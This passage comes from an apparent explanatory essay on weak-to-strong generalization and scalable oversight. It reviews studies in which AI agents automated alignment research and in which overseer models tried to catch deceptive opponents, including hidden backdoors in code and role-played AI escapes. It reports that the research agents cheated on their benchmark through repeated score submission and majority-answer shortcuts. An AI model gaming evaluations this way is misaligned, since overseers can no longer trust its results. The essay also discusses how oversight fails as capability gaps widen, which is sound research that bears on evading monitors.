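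Burns and colleagues also tested small steps directly. They put two models of intermediate size between the first and the last, and each model labelled examples to train the next, slightly larger one. This clearly improved the chess results, where large gaps had been the problem, but it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between teacher and student was widest. This works if the student's confident answers are right. But a stronger agent with different values could also be confident, and the same training would encourage it to ignore the people supervising it.

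Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their test may be too easy, because their students had read vast amounts of human writing and so had already seen work at the level they were meant to reach. The students also sometimes learned their teachers' mistakes, especially when the gap in ability was large. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It finds that the teacher's quality and what the training rewards are the main limits, and that a student that trains too long will overfit to the teacher's errors.

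The best results have improved a lot since 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, running in parallel as agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work.

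This result shows that the poor performance on preferences in 2023 was not a fixed limit. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, though another failed on programming. But the agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and see a score each time, calculated from the correct answers. They also found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often right, so they could choose it without learning anything from the teacher. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

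*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used newer agents to reduce faults such as deception and flattery. On average, the agents overtook the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers after six hours. Here too, methods were judged on benchmarks chosen in advance.

### How oversight fails as the gap widens

A supervisor also has to deal with stronger agents that try to deceive it. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), earlier work found that weak language models can judge strong ones in some conditions but fail when the gap becomes too large. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and rated each model's skill in both roles. They then related those ratings to each model's general ability, as measured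 by Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

Both scales are Elo scales, like chess ratings, on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. The table gives the estimated success rates when the opponent is 400 points above the overseer in general ability and the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
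|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the others, partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half of the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows, with debate's levelling off at about 50%.

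In debates, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, however, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger attackers more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no better hidden.

The models in the study ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points, a spread of only 274, so the estimates for a gap of 400 extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently.

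The study's most useful result for a chain of predictors concerns the size of the steps. An overseer that passes a slightly stronger model can use it to oversee the next, but every check has to succeed. If extra ability improves both sides' play at the same rate, point for point, the formula for the chance of success is:

P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

Here Δ is the total gap in ability, n is the number of steps, and A is the overseer's advantage against an opponent of equal ability. The table uses a gap of 1,200 points. In one column the overseer beats an equal opponent 99% of the time (A = 800), and in the other, half the time (A = 0).

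| Number of steps | Beats an equal 99% of the time | Beats an equal half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 83% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 57% | practically 0 |

When checking is easy, dividing the gap into steps helps enormously at first, but with 50 steps the small risks add up again, much as they did in the calculation with 0.99. Engels and colleagues find that the best step size approaches about 174 points in games that strongly favour the overseer. If the overseer has no advantage over an equal, more steps only make failure more likely. So small steps help only a predictor that can already very reliably check the conclusions of agents about as capable as itself.

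Nobody knows whether people can do this with conclusions about what to value. Engels and colleagues could count wins because they knew which player was hostile and which answer was true. Burns and colleagues had correct labels to compare with their students' answers, and Wen and colleagues had recorded human choices. There are no known answers for what people would prefer after improvement, and even reward modelling tests only what they prefer now.

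As a partial test, researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1800 and compare its predictions of the moral opinions of 2000 with the opinions people actually held. But this would measure how well the model predicted what people came to believe, for good reasons and bad, not what the people of 1800 would have wanted if they had been wiser.
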